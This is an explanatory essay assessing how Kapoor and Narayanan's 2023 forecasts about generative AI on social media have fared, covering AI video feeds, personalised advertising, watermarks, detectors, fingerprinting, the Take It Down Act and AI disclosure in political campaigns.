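Kapoor and Narayanan speculated about three ways platforms could build AI more deeply into their products. Today's recommendation systems choose from what other people have uploaded. They imagined a platform that also makes posts itself. It would fine-tune a generative model on what each user had watched and liked, then put the results in that user's feed. Platforms already get plenty of content for free, but ordinary creators can't see each viewer's history, so the platform's own posts could fit the viewer better. Kapoor and Narayanan thought cost was the only obstacle.

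They feared that such a feed would be addictive, and cited a finding that chatbots tuned for engagement kept 30% more users. The finding comes from *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The team trained a scoring model on past chats to predict how users would react to a reply. For each response, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one with the highest score. The team tested three versions on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with an untuned chatbot.

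| What the scoring model predicted | Increase in conversation length | Increase in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | 23.6% | 12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | 3.6% | 24.7% |
| Both | 16.8% | 30.3% |

These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 users of the ordinary chatbot had been active on day 30, about 13 in 100 would have been active with the best tuned version. The results also complicate the worry about addiction, because the version that aimed only at longer conversations did the least to bring people back. The version that avoided replies users rejected did twice as much. Part of the gain may come from a better product. The company was testing its own app, and the paper still has the letter X in place of some results, so the exact figure may be unreliable. A companion chatbot is also quite different from a video feed.

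In September 2025, Meta launched Vibes and OpenAI launched an app for its video model Sora, both with feeds made up entirely of AI video. Unlike with the feed in the essay, users rather than the platform decided what to generate. According to *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps*, Sora users could put themselves into ten-second clips and let others use their likeness, while Vibes users could start from their own images or remix videos they came across.

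Sora was popular only briefly. It reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January its downloads had dropped 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that the app used too much computing power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he became addicted to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks about handing the model to a start-up that makes film tools, which would not bring back the social feed. Kapoor and Narayanan were right about cost, which was still an obstacle almost three years later, even though Sora did not generate a separate video for each viewer. They paid less attention to the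 possibility that people would get bored.

Vibes has lasted longer, and Meta was still running it in August 2026. Molla reported in *Meta's Vibes AI video feed has 2 million daily active users* that it had 2 million daily users in November 2025, about three times as many as Sora. That is few for a company whose apps reached 3.5 billion people a day. Meta later said that the amount of content people generated in its AI app had tripled in a year, but Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* pointed out that users had no simple way to make such videos there before Vibes.

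By then, critics were calling mass-produced, low-quality AI content "slop", as in the headline of Dorn (2025), *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*. Slop seems to do better when a platform mixes it with other content. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) says people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, not in the Sora app. Sacra sells research to investors and is not a strong source on viewing habits, but its account fits what the essay said about entertainment. A clip in a mixed feed only has to hold someone's attention for a few seconds, while an AI-only app has to give people a reason to open it.

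Meta now plans something closer to the original idea. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told investors that its new image and video models would add "a whole new and nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to what friends and creators post. He did not explain whether Meta would generate this content on its own initiative or when users asked for it. Meta already has much of what it would need to do this, including detailed histories of its users and a language model that analyses every public feed post and short video on Instagram. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted platforms to treat this kind of product as high-risk before experimenting with it.

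### Advertisements for one person

In 2023 Google and Meta were offering generative AI to advertisers as a way to make better pictures. Kapoor and Narayanan expected that the platforms would go on to write and illustrate a different advert for each viewer, with the advertiser supplying only a prompt. The used-car dealer Carvana had already made 1.3 million personalised videos for past customers. Each showed the model the customer had bought and mentioned where they bought it and what was in the news at the time.

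Carvana could use only its own sales records, but a platform has far more data, including sensitive information that it doesn't give to advertisers. Kapoor and Narayanan feared that platforms would use this data to manipulate people. They also warned that the adverts might discriminate or make false claims about products.

Advertising has since become highly automated. Sales through Meta's automated ad tools, Advantage+, were running at $60 billion a year in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. By July 2026 Meta put the figure at over $75 billion, nearly a third of its advertising revenue at that quarter's annual rate. Google's Performance Max campaigns similarly generate text and images for advertisers and automatically place the ads.

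Much of this automation doesn't involve writing anything. An Indian clothing brand that Meta showcases saw 13% more purchases after it let the software choose its audience, placements and budget. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making adverts, but Meta says these produce variations from the advertiser's material. A separate system then predicts which advert suits each person.

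The forecast therefore came true in a different form, since personalisation mostly affects which advert a person sees rather than its content. The difference may matter less as the number of variations grows, because choosing one of a thousand versions for someone is similar to writing one for them. The worry about private data already applies, because Meta now uses a wider range of personal activity to decide which adverts people see.

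### Feeds that take instructions

The remaining idea was a feed that users could steer in ordinary language, with requests such as "No graphic videos for a week". Kapoor and Narayanan thought the main difficulty was companies' reluctance to give users this control, not the technology. They thought companies preferred an experience without friction.

Companies proved more willing to let users shape their feeds than Kapoor and Narayanan expected. By July 2026, Instagram users could type what they wanted to see into a page called "Your Algo", and Facebook had a similar tool called "Shape Your Feed". Meta reported that over 80% of the people who used the Facebook tool kept using it. That rate is high, but the people who tried the tool were probably the ones who cared most about changing their feeds.

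Meta also had a commercial reason to build these controls. A typed request can reveal someone's interests more directly than hours of watching, and Meta presented the tools to investors as part of its work on engagement, alongside double-digit growth in time spent on Instagram. A control that helped people spend less time on Instagram would be a harder test of Meta's willingness to give users control.

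## Which remedies did the authors reject, which did they propose, and how have they fared?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that making it harder to generate fakes is "neither feasible nor useful". They doubted that provenance records, watermarks or detection software would protect social media, and preferred helping platforms and fact-checkers recognise known fakes. Since then, California and the European Union have told AI companies to mark their output, text detectors have become far more accurate, and Meta has stopped paying fact-checkers in the United States.

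### Provenance records and watermarks

A provenance standard attaches a verifiable record of origin to a file. In the best-known standard, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program records how the file was made and later changed, then signs the record cryptographically so that tampering can be detected. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the scheme is voluntary, so bad actors will ignore it, and that hardly anyone used it after more than four years of development. They also cited an experiment in which such records made people question doctored media, as intended, but sometimes made them disbelieve honest media that had no record.

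A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's output. In one scheme for text, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model favours one half. Anyone with the key can check a text by counting the words from the favoured halves. A person writing 200 words would pick about 100 of them, give or take 7, from the favoured halves, so a 200-word text with 150 such words almost certainly came from the model. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that watermarks are accurate but objected that many capable models are free to download and modify. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could remove its watermark, and people could use LLaMA to rephrase a watermarked text from a better model.

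That is still a good argument against relying on marks to stop propagandists. It is weaker for the companies and ordinary users discussed in the other half of the essay, because they usually have no reason to remove a mark.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, after a delay described in Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025). It requires AI providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in their output and to offer a public detection tool. According to TechInformed, these duties cover images, video and audio, but not text. Rules under the EU's AI Act took effect on the same day, and every AI provider in the EU had until 2 December 2026 to make its content detectable.

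Early compliance was poor. In August, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, worked with the human rights group WITNESS to test 13 large providers. Seven appeared to have no public detector, and only one of the other six providers had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

Even a working detector may not help much with an image of unknown origin. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that California doesn't require companies to make their marks readable by other companies' tools. Someone who finds a suspicious picture on Facebook would have to guess which detector to try.

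Platforms also have to show the record to their users. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. California will require large platforms to display provenance data from 2027, and camera makers to offer it from 2028. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the plan is to label all AI content "fake" and much real content "real", and to display both labels prominently. A genuine video from an old phone would have neither label, which is what worried Kapoor and Narayanan.

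### Detectors

Detection software looks for statistical patterns in a finished text or image and doesn't need a watermark. Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence against it was the performance of a tool OpenAI had released in January 2023. OpenAI said in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the tool caught 26% of AI-written text in a difficult test set and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text.

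If a platform had run this classifier on 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them written by AI, it would have caught 260 of the AI posts. It would also have flagged 810 of the 9,000 human posts, so about three in four of its flags would have been false. The classifier might have done worse on real posts, because OpenAI called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew it on 20 July 2023, five weeks after the essay appeared.

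False accusations of AI use had already hurt students. One at the University of California, Davis, had panic attacks after being accused of cheating, and a Texas professor threatened to fail a whole class after asking ChatGPT whether it had written their work. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written.

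Text detectors are now much better. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested leading chatbots and specialist detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 English documents written by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the result favours its competitors at least as much.

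| Detector | AI posts caught | AI posts missed | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 classifier | 260 | 740 | 810 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 970 | 30 | about 1 | about 0.1% |

Gemini's numbers overstate how well detection works on social media, because the test documents averaged 751 words. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors. Chicago Booth reports that all three were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and many posts are that short.

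Writers can also try to avoid detection, and a tool that does very well on texts by people who aren't hiding anything can still fail against them. When Epoch AI, a research group, had models imitate particular authors, three leading detectors missed far more of the output than they did of ordinary AI text, according to The Decoder. Computer scientists at the University of Florida (2026) concluded that current detectors are neither effective nor robust.

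Kapoor and Narayanan's point that AI content is a spectrum has held up better than their criticism of text classifiers. When a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the words, the best models in Desai and colleagues' tests identified AI prose only about 80% of the time. The lightest of these edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram doesn't count such light editing as AI assistance, so some of the disagreement is about what "AI-written" means.

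### Fingerprints, fact-checkers and Community Notes

Kapoor and Narayanan's main alternative was fingerprinting, computing a compact code from a known image or video so that software can recognise copies. A fact-checker would examine a viral fake once, and every platform that shared its fingerprint could then label or remove copies, even if the person spreading it moved from one platform to another. Fingerprinting also works for photoshopped fakes, because it doesn't depend on whether AI made the image.

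Fingerprinting works less well for a real photograph with a false caption, because a label that follows the picture everywhere could end up on an honest news report. Such photographs are among the cheap fakes that outnumbered AI content in 2024, so this weakness affects some of the most common misinformation. Fingerprinting also depends on someone finding the fake first, and a new AI-generated version may have a different fingerprint.

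Twitter had built part of this by the time the essay appeared. Once raters approved a Community Note about an image, the note appeared automatically on other posts with the same image. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, found that notes about AI images were increasing by 130% a month. The growth could reflect more people writing notes as well as more AI images.

The clearest reversal was in fact-checking. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, and it did so that April, though it kept paying fact-checkers elsewhere. Meta had used fact-checkers' verdicts to label copies of debunked posts and show them to fewer people, much as Kapoor and Narayanan wanted. The replacement, a version of Community Notes, adds context without reducing a post's reach, which makes it a weaker remedy if distribution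 is the bottleneck for disinformation.

### Intimate images

Fingerprinting suits nonconsensual intimate imagery better, because nobody has to decide whether an image is true or what caption would make it misleading. StopNCII, the service Kapoor and Narayanan recommended, computes the fingerprint on the victim's device, so victims don't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating platforms receive only the fingerprint and block or remove matching uploads. Microsoft's Bing joined in 2024, and Google announced in 2025 that it would use the fingerprints in its search engine.

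The service can't act on an image the victim hasn't seen. She may have her own copy of a real photograph, but with an AI fake she may know only that someone is threatening her. An abuser can also generate another image after she reports the first. Kapoor and Narayanan called such services a stopgap, and AI image generators have made that description more accurate.

American law now goes further. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. These provisions address two of the essay's complaints, about slow removal and the harm a threat alone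 can do.

They don't address the high cost of pursuing the person who made the image. A bill to let victims sue passed the Senate in January 2026, but the House had not acted on it when Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* appeared later that year. The 48-hour deadline also starts only when the victim makes a request, so she still has to find the image herself.

### Labels and disclosure

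Kapoor and Narayanan opposed a general ban on AI content because much of it is harmless. They asked whether moderation rules should treat AI differently, since a fake video of the president does the same harm whether it was made with AI or with an actor in a very good mask. But they wanted platforms to publish how much AI content they carry and to consider making users label it, even if labelling reduced engagement. They also wanted transparency, consent and oversight in place before platforms experimented with personalised AI content.

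By 2024 Meta, TikTok and YouTube all required users to label realistic AI content. But labels are easy to make useless. The American Prospect (2026) noted that a deepfake of James Talarico, released by Senate Republicans in 2026, had the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters in a bottom corner. The California and EU marking rules also don't provide the conditions that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted for personalised content, because people can find a feed addictive even when they know AI made it.

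The best evidence on disclosure in campaigns comes from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, November 2026). The researchers collected websites, emails and X posts from 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025, and ran detectors on the text and images. The detectors flagged 7.6% of the text samples and 6.1% of the images. AI use rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for state legislatures and the US House, and challengers used AI more than incumbents did. Only one campaign disclosed AI content on its website. The researchers found no disclosure by the candidate or the platform in a sample of 505 X posts with flagged images.

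The image results need more caution than the text results. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge the images, after testing it on 340 pictures, half of them AI-generated. In that test, it wrongly flagged about one in ten of the real pictures, or 5.2% of the full set. At that rate, false alarms could account for every campaign image it flagged. The rate on campaign images must have been lower, but nobody knows how many of the 505 needed a label.

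The researchers also compared candidates before and after their states passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections, using other states as a control. They found no measurable overall effect on how much AI content candidates used. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, but this was the one positive result among several comparisons and may be due to chance. The researchers don't claim the laws caused it.

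This doesn't show that candidates broke the laws. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, so a candidate who polishes a policy page with ChatGPT doesn't have to disclose it. Candidates also have a reason not to disclose AI use. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite an experiment in which voters rated candidates as less authentic and trustworthy when told that the candidates' materials used AI.

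The essay has a gap here, because counting AI content or enforcing a rule to label it requires detecting it, and Kapoor and Narayanan expected detection to fail in the long run.

For counting, the best answer is that a platform doesn't need to be right about each post. If it knows how often its detector errs, it can correct the total:

true AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

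OpenAI's old classifier would have flagged 10.7% of the 10,000 posts. Subtracting 9% leaves 1.7%, and dividing that by 17% gives 10%, the true share, even though most of the flags were false. But the method needs accurate error rates. If the classifier flagged 10% of human posts instead of 9%, the same calculation would give about 15%. Modern detectors leave much less room for this kind of error. They are also cheap to run on a sample, since checking 10,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $270 at the prices Desai and colleagues report.

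Labelling individual posts is harder than estimating totals because a mistake means falsely accusing a particular person. Platforms could base those labels on users' declarations, hidden marks and fingerprints of known fakes, and use detectors only for the totals. People determined to deceive would often avoid the labels, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted, but platforms could still label most ordinary AI content.

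### Public education and chatbots as checkers

Kapoor and Narayanan also wanted people to learn about generative AI by using it, and experts to turn viral fakes, such as the 2023 image of the pope in a puffer jacket, into lessons. They knew that visual clues wouldn't last, since newer models had already stopped drawing malformed hands. People would have to judge the source instead, which is hard when trust in the media is low and powerful people dismiss real evidence as AI-generated.

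Many people now ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a test of this that the Brennan Center ran between February and August 2026. The team used AI tools to make false election images, including a government memo and a raid on a voter registration drive, then asked chatbots whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* describes the same failure in ChatGPT, with an image that many specialist detectors quickly recognised as AI-generated.

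The Brennan Center repeated the test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still did badly. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explains that most of them didn't check for the labels the law requires. Norden said Gemini was the exception. It read the hidden data and became more accurate, and its answers noted when that data was inconclusive. Companies could fix much of this by having their chatbots read existing marks, which is easier than recognising a fake by its appearance. This is becoming more necessary, because by October Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on the images it made.

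The chatbots did better with text in the same tests. All six rejected false claims about elections, even when the testers pressed them, though half of their answers contained an error or a bad citation. Asking a chatbot whether a story is true may therefore work better than asking it whether a picture is real.

### Who should pay

Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that their remedies might push costs on to fact-checkers, journalists and platforms, while the companies that make the generators pay nothing. But they argued that watermarks and detectors are ineffective, even if they seem fairer because AI companies build them, and that AI companies could pay in other ways. Facebook had funded StopNCII and built its technology, so AI companies could pay for similar services for deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggested higher taxes on AI companies to fund public work.

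Separating who does the work from who pays for it is a good reply, but the money has to come from a source that companies can't cut off. Meta's fact-checkers lost their American funding when the company changed its mind, and StopNCII also began with voluntary support. A tax would provide funding that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill.

The distinction between AI companies and third parties has also become less clear since 2023. Meta and Google each run both image generators and large social platforms, and Grok is part of X. When one of these companies removes a fake made with its own tool, it bears the cost itself. Fact-checkers, victims and election offices are still third parties. So far, lawmakers have imposed costs on AI companies mainly by requiring marks and detectors, the remedies that Kapoor and Narayanan trusted least.
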